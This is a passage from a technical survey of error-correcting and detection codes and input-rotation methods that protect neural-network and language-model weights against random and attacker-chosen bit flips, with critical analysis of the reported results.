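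In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) list the accuracy of the first two methods under bursts of errors, using figures from the E3-CODE paper. The table shows results with 6% of bits flipped.

| Data and network | Original accuracy | Value-aware | E3-CODE | E3-CODE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 65.1% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
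| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 71.5% | 20.9% | 36.9% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 77.0% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 64.0% |

With 1.5% of bits flipped, the largest accuracy loss across eight networks was 3.3 points for value-aware parity, 1.6 for E3-CODE and 0.4 for E3-CODE-H. All three tolerate far more errors than SEC-DED could. At 6%, the losses vary greatly, and the two networks designed for small devices, MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet-B0, lose the most accuracy. They have few weights, so each weight probably matters more. These comparisons come from E3-CODE's own developers and do not include deliberately chosen flips.

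### UniCASE for 16-bit floating point

*UniCASE* (Hassan and Rehman, 2026) defines a 16-bit format for floating-point weights, with 11 data bits and 5 parity bits. The data bits are the sign, the four lowest exponent bits, the five highest mantissa bits, and a single range bit that replaces the rest of the exponent.

One bit is enough because trained weights use only a small part of the exponent's range. In 32-bit floating point, weights with an absolute value between 2⁻¹⁵ and 2 have an exponent that starts with 0111, and those between 2 and 2¹⁷ have one that starts with 1000. UniCASE stores 0 for the lower range and 1 for the upper one, and sets weights below 0.0001 to zero.

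The weight 0.34375 from the earlier floating-point example has the exponent 01111101 and a mantissa that begins with 01100. UniCASE therefore stores a sign of 0, a range bit of 0, exponent bits 1101, mantissa bits 01100, and then the parity. Before using the weight, the computer expands it into a standard 16-bit format and fills the missing mantissa bits with a fixed pattern.

Five parity bits can produce 2⁵ = 32 different results when the computer checks them. Correcting every single flip and every run of two or three adjacent flips in 16 bits would require 46 results. Hassan and Rehman measured how much accuracy fell when they flipped bits at each position, then used those measurements to decide how to assign the 32 results.

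| Bits | Number | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, range bit and the two highest exponent bits kept | 4 | One flip, or two or three adjacent flips |
| The other two exponent bits and the two highest mantissa bits | 4 | One flip |
| The next three mantissa bits | 3 | None |
| Parity | 5 | One flip, or two or three adjacent flips |

Without any flips, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 80.3% for ResNet-18 and fell from 79.6% to 79.2% for MobileNet-V2. Five language models lost no accuracy on two tasks of judging whether a text is positive or negative. Two of them scored 43% and 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so those results are weak evidence that the format preserves accuracy. The conversion needs no retraining and halves the storage of a 32-bit network.

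Gracia-Moran and colleagues designed an earlier format that stores parity in exponent bits they assumed never change. When Hassan and Rehman tested it on CIFAR-100, one version kept ResNet-18 at 78.5% accuracy but left MobileNet-V2 at 1%, no better than guessing. Under random flips, UniCASE was consistently more accurate than this format and one other, but the tests used low rates of at most one flip per million bits of the original 32-bit model, and 97% of the errors were single flips. Calculating the parity takes up to 30% fewer operations than it would with a code that corrects all 46 patterns.

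The code can fail to correct flips that are not adjacent. In the published version, flipping both the sign bit and the highest exponent bit that UniCASE keeps gives the same check result as flipping one parity bit. The computer then changes that parity bit, which was correct, and leaves the weight with the wrong sign and a magnitude 256 times too large or too small. Random faults rarely hit both bits, but an attacker who knows the format could target them.

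### SANAI

Ordinary memory codes try to leave as few wrong bits as possible. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) argues that a code for a neural network should instead aim to preserve the network's accuracy. SANAI follows this approach by spending many parity bits on a few important data bits. It works on networks that are already trained and quantized:

1. The program flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures how far accuracy falls. It protects the most sensitive layers first, until they make up a chosen share of the weights.
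2. In each protected layer, it takes only the top three or four bits of every weight and calculates parity for them.
3. It hides the parity in the low bits of the remaining layers, which Rahaman and colleagues call carriers.
4. When loading the network, the computer uses a secret key to read the parity and then corrects the protected bits.

SANAI generates its parity bits with BCH codes, which let the designer choose how many flips each codeword can correct. The stronger of its two codes corrects 12. One codeword can cover the top four bits of 12 weights, for a total of 48 data bits and 88 parity bits. The code can repair all 12 sign bits in that codeword if they all flip. The lowest four bits of each weight are unprotected, but flipping one changes the weight only slightly.

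The carrier weights lose a lot of precision by holding this much parity. Each protected weight needs 88/12, or about 7.3, parity bits, which is nearly as many bits as the weight itself has. If a carrier weight can hide five bits, one codeword fills 18 carrier weights. Using the top three bits, this method can then protect at most about 48% of a network before the carriers are full. The parity doesn't fit in a network with 4-bit weights.

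Rahaman and colleagues write that hiding parity bits in a weight changes it by at most one step of its lowest bit. That can be true only if each weight hides one bit. Hiding five bits fixes the weight's five lowest bits, and the nearest integer with the required pattern can be 16 steps away. Rahaman and colleagues nevertheless report that protected CIFAR networks are as accurate as the originals when no bits flip.

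The key produces a random-looking sequence of bits. In the simplest version of SANAI, the program reverses a parity bit wherever the sequence has a 1, then writes the result into the lowest bit of a carrier weight. Reading with the same key recovers the parity bits, but any other key gives noise. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that this also discourages theft, since a copied network cannot be repaired without the key. But a thief who stores the copy in reliable memory would have few errors to repair. With the wrong key and no bit flips, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 still had an accuracy of 94.88%.

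In the main test on that network, the 1% of weights most sensitive to errors were spread over 14 layers that held 24.8% of all weights. Protecting those layers kept accuracy at 95.0% at a bit error rate of 6%, compared with 15.0% without protection. The method used no retraining and no extra memory. The hidden parity bits make up about 23% of the network's bits, almost twice the share that ordinary error-correcting memory adds. Because whole layers are protected, the program doesn't have to record which individual weights are sensitive, but it protects about 25 weights for every sensitive one.

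### When the carriers have errors too

The 95.0% result assumes that bits flip only in the protected layers and that the other three-quarters of the network, including all the parity bits, stays free of errors. Rahaman and colleagues say this fits low-voltage memory and Rowhammer, where errors can be confined to one region. But if a designer has enough reliable memory for three-quarters of a network, the simplest defence is to store the sensitive quarter in it.

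In other tests, they flipped carriers at the same rate as the protected layers. The table shows the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with about 19% of its weights protected. "Scattered" means the key spreads each codeword's parity over many places in the carriers.

| Condition | 6% of bits flipped | 12% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers free of errors | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| Errors in carriers, parity scattered | 93.9% | 89.3% |
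| Errors in carriers, parity in sequence | 93.8% | 78.8% |
| Errors everywhere, no protection | 10.3% | 10.8% |

The losses look modest, but they are hard to reconcile with the code's limit of 12 correctable flips per codeword. If the bits carrying the parity are error-free, only the 48 data bits can flip, and a 12% flip rate gives about six flips per codeword on average, well within the limit. If the parity can flip too, about 125 bits are exposed and the average rises to 15. About three-quarters of codewords should then have too many flips to correct. Even at a 6% flip rate, about one codeword in 27 should fail.

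Scattering the parity does not change these averages. The unprotected carriers, which make up four-fifths of the network, would also have 12% of their bits flipped, including sign bits. An accuracy of 89.3% under those conditions needs an explanation or an independent test.

In another of their tests, protecting more of the network lowered accuracy. At a 6% bit error rate, accuracy fell from 95.0% with 24.8% of the network protected to 79.1% with 56.5% protected, because the carriers ran out of room and the program stored some parity where errors could reach it. The language model Qwen2.5-7B had the same problem. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 77.9% to 51.9% at a 6% bit error rate when some of the parity was exposed.

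The assumption of clean carriers also affects the comparison with E3-CODE-H, which stores parity next to the data, so the same burst can corrupt both. With 6% of bits flipped, SANAI kept 97% of its original accuracy and E3-CODE-H kept 94%, a difference small enough that clean carriers could explain it.

### Chosen flips

An attacker can defeat an error-correcting code by flipping more bits in one codeword than the code can correct. Progressive bit search does this even though it isn't designed to, because sensitive weights lie close together in the early layers. SANAI therefore uses a secret key to decide which weights share a codeword. This puts neighbouring weights in different codewords, and an attacker without the key cannot tell which weights are grouped together.

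Rahaman and colleagues tested this with 500 flips chosen by progressive bit search. They protected 10% of each network with a weaker BCH code that corrects four flips per codeword. The table compares accuracy after the same flips with and without the scattering.

| Data and network | Neighbours share a codeword | Weights scattered by key |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10.1% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 94.8% |
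| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.2% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.9% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.7% | 81.9% |

When neighbouring weights shared a codeword, the CIFAR networks did no better with the code than without it. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had 22 codewords with more than four flips, including one with 14. After neighbouring weights were scattered across different codewords, none had more than three. Smaller networks did worse even with the stronger code, with CIFAR-10 accuracy of 64.1% for MobileNet-V2 and 10.3% for EfficientNet-B0.

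The ImageNet ResNet-18 failed even though the code corrected every codeword, because other flips hit the 90% of the network that SANAI did not protect. Accuracy was 75.4% after 100 flips and 50.6% after 250. The search had chosen its flips on the unprotected network, so most of them hit weights that the code repaired. An attacker who knows which layers are unprotected could target only those, but the tests on image classifiers do not include such an attacker.

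In a test on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten sign flips in one layer lowered the MMLU score from 71.0% to 27.0%. SANAI left that layer unprotected when it covered 10% or 20% of the weights, and the score stayed at 27.0%. When it covered 30%, the layer was included and the error-correcting code restored the model exactly.

SANAI did much better against the targeted attack *T-BFA* because it protected the final layer, where 97% of that attack's flips landed. The attack's success rate fell from 95.3% to 4.5% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and from about 98% to about 8% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. LEAN's retraining alone had barely affected *T-BFA* on ImageNet.

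Rahaman and colleagues also tested against an attacker who knows the code and flips 13 bits in a codeword, one more than the code can correct. They measured the damage to a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, by its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The model's normal perplexity was 17.65.

| What the attacker knows | Perplexity after 650 flips | Perplexity after 1,300 flips |
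|---|---|---|
| Neighbours share a codeword | 37,635 | 93,819 |
| Weights scattered, key unknown | 17.65 | 17.65 |
| Weights scattered, key known | 1,170 | 312,778 |

Without a defence, 26 flips raised perplexity to 11,935. The scattering works very well against flips in protected layers as long as the key stays secret. If the attacker has the key, the scattering still makes the attack harder, but 1,300 flips destroy the model.

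### Decoding time

Before the network can run, the computer has to read the parity from the carriers and decode every codeword. Rahaman and colleagues give a formula for the number of steps in decoding but no measured time. For a code with 127 positions that corrects 12 flips, the formula gives about 1,700 basic steps per codeword. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 24.8% of its weights protected has about 231,000 codewords, so decoding them all takes roughly 390 million steps, however few bits have flipped. A program could do this once when it loads the network, but it would have to decode them again to repair later flips.

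A small circuit checks weights on their way from memory to the processor, so that they are decoded only when there is an error. It uses a separate, shorter BCH code with parity in the lowest bits, and adds 0.41% to the area of the test chip. In simulation, it detected all of about 70,000 single flips without delaying the network. A check takes 1.27 nanoseconds along the circuit's longest signal path. The circuit only flags errors, so the network keeps running on the damaged weights until the software has decoded them. A version that repairs weights immediately would need a buffer as large as the whole network.

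## Codes that detect or approximately repair changed weights

Ordinary error-correcting codes restore every protected bit, but a network rarely needs exact weights. Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly with little effect on accuracy, and a network usually still works with a few weights set to zero. A weight that becomes far too large does much more damage. A code can therefore use fewer parity bits if it only detects that a weight has changed, or replaces the weight with a rough value. In an example from *RangeGuard*, restoring a completely scrambled 32-bit number exactly can take 64 parity bits, while restoring a 4-bit label for its approximate size takes only 8.

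### A longer codeword for each weight

Two's complement uses all 16 patterns of four bits, so any flip in a 4-bit weight produces another valid weight and can't be detected from the stored bits. DeepNcode, the method of Velčický and colleagues, stores each weight as a longer codeword and leaves most of the possible patterns unused. A few flips then produce a pattern that doesn't represent any weight.

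The distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ. A code's minimum distance is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. If the minimum distance is d, up to d − 1 flips cannot turn one codeword into another, so the computer always detects them.

A seven-bit code for 4-bit weights starts with one codeword for each of the four bits.

| Bit of the weight | Codeword |
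|---|---|
| sign bit (worth −8) | 1111111 |
| worth 4 | 1100101 |
| worth 2 | 0010111 |
| worth 1 | 1001011 |

The computer combines the codewords for all the bits that are 1, writing a 1 in each position where an odd number of those codewords have a 1. The weight 5 is 0101 in binary, so it becomes 1100101 combined with 1001011, which is 0101110. The weight −3 is 1101 in two's complement, so its encoding also includes the sign bit's codeword and becomes 1010001. Changing 5 into −3 takes seven bit flips in this code, compared with one in two's complement.

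Combining two codewords in this way puts a 1 wherever they differ, and the result is always another codeword. The distance between two different codewords is therefore the number of 1s in one of the code's 15 non-zero codewords. Seven of these have three 1s, seven have four and one has seven, so the minimum distance is 3 and the code detects any two flips.

Six bits are too few for 16 codewords with a minimum distance of 3. At that distance, no pattern can be one flip away from two different codewords, so each n-bit codeword needs n + 1 patterns to itself, its own and the n that are one flip away. With six bits, the 16 codewords would need 16 × 7 = 112 patterns, but only 64 exist. With seven bits, they need 16 × 8 = 128, exactly the number available.

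The next table shows the effect of extra bits. The five-bit code uses an ordinary parity bit and is included for comparison. The other codes are from DeepNcode.

| Weight | Stored bits | Extra storage | Minimum distance | Flips always detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 5 | 25% | 2 | 1 |
| 4-bit | 7 | 75% | 3 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 8 | 100% | 4 | 3 |
| 4-bit | 9 | 125% | 4 | 3 |
| 8-bit | 12 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
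| 8-bit | 13 | 62.5% | 4 | 3 |
| 8-bit | 14 | 75% | 4 | 3 |

The longest code in each group does not raise the minimum distance, although it moves some pairs of codewords farther apart.

Velčický and colleagues used 7,500 simulated attacks to decide which codeword should represent each weight. The top bit changed in 71% of the altered weights in 4-bit networks and 80% in 8-bit ones, so they assigned the most distant codewords to weights that differ only in that bit. They report that an attacker then needs 6.6 to 7.6 times as many flips against 4-bit networks and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many against 8-bit ones. For a 4-bit ResNet-20 with seven-bit codewords, the average number of flips needed by progressive bit search rises from 15 to 100. The smallest increase was 3.7 times, on a 4-bit VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-100. Progressive bit search often changes several bits of the same weight, and the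 code adds fewer flips to such changes.

Velčický and colleagues calculated these figures without attacking a protected network. They took the weight changes that had worked against an unprotected network and counted how many flips the same changes would need in the new code. An attacker who knows the code can choose changes that need fewer flips. Turning 5 into −3 takes seven flips, but turning 5 into −8 takes only three and moves the weight farther. With the seven-bit code, a defender should therefore assume that an attacker needs about three flips for each changed weight.

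The 13-bit code also needs much more storage than ordinary error-correcting memory. Both have a minimum distance of 4, but the 13-bit code adds 62.5% to storage, compared with 12.5% for ordinary error-correcting memory. The advantage is that an attacker needs at least four flips in every weight, whereas four well-placed flips in an ordinary 72-bit codeword could change four weights at once.

### What has to follow detection

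DeepNcode leaves the weights' values unchanged and needs no retraining, so clean accuracy stays the same. But it only detects flips, so the computer still has to reload the weight from a clean copy, set it to zero or stop using the network. *LM-Fix* (2025) combines detection with a recovery step for language models. A computer could instead replace an invalid pattern with the nearest codeword. The seven-bit code is a Hamming code, so this would correct single flips but not double ones.

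On a desktop processor, decoding a 4-bit ResNet-20 took 0.31 milliseconds and running the network took 0.83. Decoding before every run would add 37% to the running time, so Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding once every 1,000 runs, which makes the delay negligible.

They argue that regular checks could detect 100% of attacks, because Rowhammer flips bits slowly, but they did not test this. They cite a speed of 0.31 bits per second and conclude that an attack needing 36 flips would take 11 seconds. It would take nearly two minutes, so they seem to have multiplied where they should have divided. The length of the whole attack is the wrong measure anyway, because a completed change leaves a valid codeword, so a check detects a weight only while it is partly changed. At 0.31 flips per second, an attacker who needs three flips to reach another valid codeword leaves the weight invalid for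 about six seconds, so the checks would have to run at least that often.

Checksums over large groups of weights take far less storage. According to Velčický and colleagues, HASHTAG detects all attacks on ResNet-18 with 1.8 kilobytes of extra memory and 0.01% more computation. RADAR detects 96.1% with 5.6 kilobytes, but an attacker can defeat it with one more flip if the checksums are not in protected memory. DeepNcode needs no protected memory for checksums, but it assumes that the attacker cannot change the decoding program.

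### Setting damaged weights to zero

If there is no clean copy of a changed weight, zero is a reasonable replacement, because most trained weights are close to it. In *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017) call this weight nulling. They store each weight in 16 bits and use the lowest bit as a parity bit, set so that the number of 1s is even. When the computer reads a weight with an odd number of 1s, it uses zero instead.

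The table shows the highest bit error rate at which each network kept at least 95% of its original accuracy. The film-review network classifies reviews as positive or negative. Qin and colleagues flipped bits in one of its layers at a time.

| Task | Without nulling | With nulling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.0001% | 0.025% |
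| Film reviews, recurrent layer | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Film reviews, word layer | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Nulling helped the fragile networks most, raising the tolerable bit-flip rate by a factor of 50 on CIFAR-10 and 250 on the cat and dog pictures. It needs no extra storage or retraining, and giving up the lowest bit of a 16-bit weight hardly affects its value. An 8-bit weight loses more precision, because giving up its lowest bit doubles the spacing between the few values available.

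Two flips in the same weight go undetected, because they leave the number of 1s even. This happens to about one 16-bit weight in 8,500 at a bit error rate of 0.1%, and to about one in 100 at 1%. When clustered errors scramble a whole weight, half of the possible results have an even number of 1s, and in *RangeGuard*'s simulations about half of such faults went undetected. An attacker who knows about the check can flip the top bit and any low bit together, so nulling only doubles the number of flips needed per weight.

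Zeroing can also do more harm than the flip. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1.27 to 1.27. A flip in the lowest bit of the stored value changes a weight by less than 0.0001, but the weight is still zeroed. If the weight was 1.2, this removes one of the layer's strongest connections to correct a negligible error. A random flip in one of the 16 bits changes a weight in this layer by 0.16 on average, so zeroing reduces the average error only for weights smaller than that in magnitude. Most weights are that small, which explains why the method works overall, but an attacker can delete any large weight with a single flip.

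Later codes tolerate many more random errors. Lee and Yang report that value-aware parity, which corrects flips, preserved network accuracy at bit error rates that were on average 122.5 times as high as with weight nulling.

Qin and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage from flips without checking for them. They sorted all the 16-bit patterns by their number of 1s and assigned them to the weights in that order. A flip adds or removes a single 1, so it can only move a weight to a pattern with one more or one fewer 1. The largest jump shrinks very slowly as the number of bits grows, and with 16 bits it is still about 27% of the range, compared with 50% for ordinary binary numbers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved only slightly.

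### Restoring the approximate size

Graphics processors usually store 16 parity bits with every 256 bits of data. That is enough to correct one flipped bit, or a few neighbouring ones, but some memory faults damage up to 32 bits at once. RangeGuard uses the same 16 parity bits to protect the approximate size of each number instead of its exact bits:

1. When the computer writes a block, a circuit gives each number a short label for the range it falls in.
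2. The circuit calculates parity for the labels, stores it with the data and discards the labels.
3. When the computer reads the block, the circuit works out the labels again from the stored numbers and checks them against the parity.
4. If a number has moved to another range, the circuit recovers the original label and substitutes a fixed value from that range.

The parity comes from a Reed–Solomon code, which corrects whole groups of bits no matter how many bits in a group are wrong. RangeGuard divides the block into eight 32-bit parts. One version uses 4-bit labels and can correct two damaged parts, or up to 64 flipped bits. The other uses 8-bit labels and has narrower ranges, but can correct only one part. RangeGuard does not repair flips that leave a number in its range, and these flips use none of the code's capacity.

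In the 16-bit BF16 format, two numbers share each label, so the first version has two bits for each number. RangeGuard gives this example of the four possible ranges.

| Absolute value | Value after repair |
|---|---|
| below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 or more | 8 |

If a flip in the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.34375 into roughly 10³⁸, the circuit restores the lowest range and the network uses 0.5, which leaves an error of about 0.16. For a weight between 0 and 2, the error can't exceed 1.5 as long as the sign is right.

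Even a bounded error can be large compared with the weight. A weight of 0.02 would also become 0.5, an error 24 times as large as setting it to zero would cause. The highest range has no upper limit, so a value of 100 would become 8. The designers chose these ranges for numbers that mostly lie between −12 and 12, which suits the signals inside a language model better than its weights. They found that accuracy falls sharply if the assumed spread is much too large or too small.

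The RangeGuard tests used a mixture of single flips and clustered faults. The table gives the approximate bit error rate at which each unprotected model's accuracy dropped sharply and the highest rate at which the protected model's accuracy stayed close to normal. The two Llama models are language models and were tested on multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Unprotected model fails | Protected model still close to normal |
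|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Weight nulling and value-aware parity did little better than no protection in these tests, mainly because they handle clustered errors poorly. Both were also at a disadvantage because their inventors designed them for fixed ranges or 8-bit integers rather than BF16.

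The rates look very low because the tests also flipped bits in the signals between layers. Llama-3.2-1B has about 1 billion weights but produced about 156 billion signal values in each trial, so fewer than 1% of the flips hit a weight. The results are much stronger evidence about protecting signals than about protecting stored weights.

RangeGuard needs no storage beyond the existing parity bits and no retraining. Reading from memory takes one extra clock cycle, which slowed a simulated GPU by 0.008% on average over 11 general-purpose programs and by less than 0.05% in the worst case. The larger version needs circuitry equivalent to about 21,900 simple logic gates, which a GPU's owner cannot add to an existing chip. Memory protected by RangeGuard also no longer has small errors corrected exactly, so harmless flips stay in place and can accumulate. The operating system can keep an ordinary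 error-correcting code for data that must be exact.

All the tests used random faults. The BF16 ranges depend only on the exponent, so the circuit does not detect a flipped sign bit, and an attacker could flip any number of them without triggering a repair.

### A code made of real numbers

The codes above protect bits or labels. *Repair Brain Damage* instead makes a layer's weights satisfy a set of equations, so that damage shows up as an equation that no longer holds. Suppose one input feeds four outputs through the weights 0.3, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. These weights satisfy

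w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 0

w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ + 4w₄ = 0

If a flip raises the second weight by 1.28 to 0.88, the first total becomes 1.28 and the second becomes 2.56. The first total is the size of the error. Dividing the second total by the first gives 2, so the error is in the second weight. Subtracting 1.28 from that weight restores −0.4 exactly.

Errors of 0.64 in both the first and third weights would give the same two totals, so correcting several errors takes more equations. The method adds hundreds of them with random coefficients. To repair a damaged layer H̃, the decoder looks for the error E that solves

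minimize Σ |Eᵢⱼ|, where H̃ − E satisfies every equation

Minimizing the sum of absolute values favours solutions with mostly zero entries, which matches damage that changes only a few weights. Standard linear programming software can solve this minimization problem.

A designer can impose the equations after training by moving the weights to the nearest values that satisfy them. For example, to make a column of weights add up to zero, the designer subtracts the column's average from each weight. The layer keeps the same number of weights, but fewer of them can be set independently.

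The first equation also provides a quick check while the network runs. If every column adds up to zero, the layer's outputs also add up to zero for any input. With an input of 2, the four outputs in the example are 0.6, −0.8, −0.2 and 0.4. After the flip, they add up to 2.56. An arithmetic mistake would also change the total, so the check covers errors in computation as well as memory. The method corrects such a mistake by, in effect, repairing the weights and recalculating the outputs, which helps only if the second calculation is right.

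In one test, 1,012 equations protected the 5,120 weights in the output layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. With up to 210 damaged weights, accuracy stayed close to the original 93.18%. The classifier could tolerate the zero-sum requirement because subtracting a column's average shifts the outputs for all ten classes by the same amount, so the highest one stays the highest. The paper calls this tolerance surprising, but only the random equations could have lowered accuracy.

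In the other test, the first layer of a digit classifier also withstood up to 210 errors among about 200,000 weights. The paper's figures for this test conflict. It reports 70 to 420 errors in total, but 5 to 30 errors in each of 56 groups would make 280 to 1,680.

Neither test used bit flips. The memory errors were random real numbers, typically around 2, and the computation errors were only about 0.01, probably too small to affect many answers. Real flips raise problems these tests could not show. Rounding the weights to 8-bit integers would break the random equations slightly, so the decoder would have to tolerate small mismatches. If a flip turns a floating-point weight into 10³⁸, the result keeps too few digits for subtraction to recover the original value.

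Bit flips in a quantized layer can satisfy the equations and go undetected, although the paper argues that such errors are practically impossible. Its argument holds for random real numbers, but bit flips change weights by fixed steps. Flipping the sign bit lowers a positive weight by 128s and raises a negative one by the same amount, so a flip in one positive and one negative weight in the same column cancels out. The outputs still add up to zero, so the decoder never starts.

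The method adds no weights, but the 500 random equations in the CIFAR-10 test have 2.56 million coefficients, 500 times the number of weights they protect. The paper suggests sharing equations between layers, and a program could also regenerate the coefficients when needed. The paper gives no decoding times.

### Detection, bounded error and exact recovery

The table compares the four methods. The last column gives the smallest number of flips that can change a weight without setting off the method's check.

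| Method | Guarantee | Error after repair | Extra storage | Flips that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNcode | Detects any 2 or 3 flips in a weight | None, if a clean copy exists | 50–125% | 3 or 4 in one weight |
| Weight nulling | Detects any odd number of flips in a weight | The size of the weight | None | 2 in one weight |
| RangeGuard | Restores the range in one or two damaged parts of a block | Limited by the width of the range | None beyond existing parity | 1, if the range stays the same |
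| Real-number code | Exact recovery if few enough weights are damaged | None, if decoding succeeds | Coefficients of the equations | 2 in one column of integer weights |

If a server keeps a clean copy of the network, it only needs to detect changed weights, and a checksum in protected memory does this with much less overhead than DeepNcode. A device that cannot stop to reload must repair the weights on the spot. Weight nulling is the easiest method to add because it needs only software. RangeGuard handles clustered faults far better, but the chip's maker has to build it in. For exact repair, the binary codes in the previous section are safer because researchers have tested them on real patterns of flipped bits.

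## Hardening language models without retraining

Retraining is practical for an image classifier with 11 million weights, but less so for a language model, which may have billions. Its owner may not have the original training data, and further training on a narrower set of texts can make the model forget other things it has learned. FaR, which splits important connections, and SANAI, which stores parity bits in less important weights, avoid retraining. So does a third approach, which rotates the inputs and weights of each layer so that no single weight is multiplied by a very large input.

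A model's size does little to protect it from bit flips chosen by an attacker. In *AttentionBreaker*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) flipped three bits in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights, and its MMLU score fell from 67.3% to 0%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the damaged model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

### Rare failures from random flips

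Perplexity, the measure of text prediction used in the SANAI tests, comes from the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were choosing at random among 20 equally likely tokens.

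Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, at a bit error rate of 3 in 10,000. The model's normal perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is about 25. The damage had little effect in most of the 500 trials, but perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

OPT-125M has about 85 million weights in its linear layers, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. If a single fatal bit caused each failure, the 5.2% failure rate implies that only about 180 of the 680 million bits are fatal. An earlier version of the paper reported that Qwen2.5-7B, which has more than 75 times as many weights in these layers, failed in 3.15% of 2,000 trials at the same error rate. By the same estimate, it has about 110 fatal bits, so it was only slightly less likely to fail despite being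 much larger.

Liu and Chen found the bits responsible with a binary search, repeatedly halving the set of suspect flips and keeping the half that still caused the failure. With 200,000 flips, this takes about 18 rounds. Two of the worst failures came from different bits, but both were in weights that multiply the same input of the same layer. That input was about 6, while most others were between −0.2 and 0.2. Since the input multiplies the change a flip makes to a weight, the same flip did about 30 times as much damage there as it would have almost anywhere else in the layer.

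They found similar weights in two larger models. Each row of the table shows damage caused by a single sign-bit flip. The last two columns describe the input that the damaged weight multiplies.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip | Largest value of the input | Rank among the layer's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 7.81 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 9.44 | 1st of 4,096 |
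| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 141.00 | 1st of 3,584 |

Three cases are not many, but it is very unlikely that all three would rank so high by chance. All three weights are also near the start of their models, where an error passes through almost every later layer, so large inputs may not be the whole explanation.

### Why rotation leaves the output unchanged

A linear layer multiplies a row of inputs x by a table of weights W to give the output y = xW. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying x by Q rotates or reflects it without changing its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The transpose Qᵀ, which is Q with its rows and columns swapped, undoes the rotation. Multiplying by Q and then by Qᵀ therefore changes nothing, and

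y = xW = x(QQᵀ)W = (xQ)(QᵀW)

The computer can store QᵀW in place of W and rotate the inputs while the model runs. The output would be the same in exact arithmetic, but the program has to quantize the rotated weights again, which changes the rounding errors slightly.

Suppose a layer has inputs 5 and 0 and weights 0.1 and −0.2, so its output is 0.5. Take the rotation

Q = [ 0.6  0.8 ; −0.8  0.6 ]

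where the semicolon separates the two rows. The rotated inputs are 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. The rotated weights are 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.22 and 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.04. The output is still 3 × 0.22 − 4 × 0.04 = 0.5.

Now suppose a flip moves one stored weight by 1.28.

| Damaged weight | Output error without rotation | Output error with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| first | 6.40 | 3.84 |
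| second | 0 | 5.12 |

Rotation lowers the worst error from 6.40 to 5.12, but a flip in the second weight now does damage too. The average squared error is 20.48 in both columns. Any rotation leaves this average unchanged if the flip step stays the same, because rotation preserves the sum of the squared inputs. But rotation replaces a few huge errors with many moderate ones, which the later layers are more likely to tolerate.

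With more inputs, the worst error falls much further. If a rotation spreads an input of 5 evenly over n positions, each receives 5/√n. With 4,096 positions, each receives about 0.08, and the worst error falls from 6.4 to 0.1.

### Choosing the rotation

Liu and Chen call their method RoR. It works as follows:

1. The program runs sample text through the model and records the largest absolute value that each input of a layer reaches.
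2. It sorts the inputs by these peaks and decides how widely to spread each one, with the widest spread for the highest peaks.
3. It builds the rotation from stages that combine inputs in pairs. A stage might replace a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Each further stage doubles the number of positions an input can reach, so eleven stages spread it over 2,048.
4. It multiplies the layer's weights by the inverse rotation and quantizes the result.
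5. While the model runs, the computer rotates the inputs before each multiplication.

The first four steps happen once, before anyone uses the model. If the program spreads the Qwen2.5-7B input's peak of 141 evenly over 2,048 positions, each position receives only about 3.

The sorting matters because some inputs are mixed more than others. After 100 chosen bit flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 5.31 when Liu and Chen sorted the inputs first and about 181,000 when they assigned inputs to the same rotation at random.

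### How well the rotated models hold up

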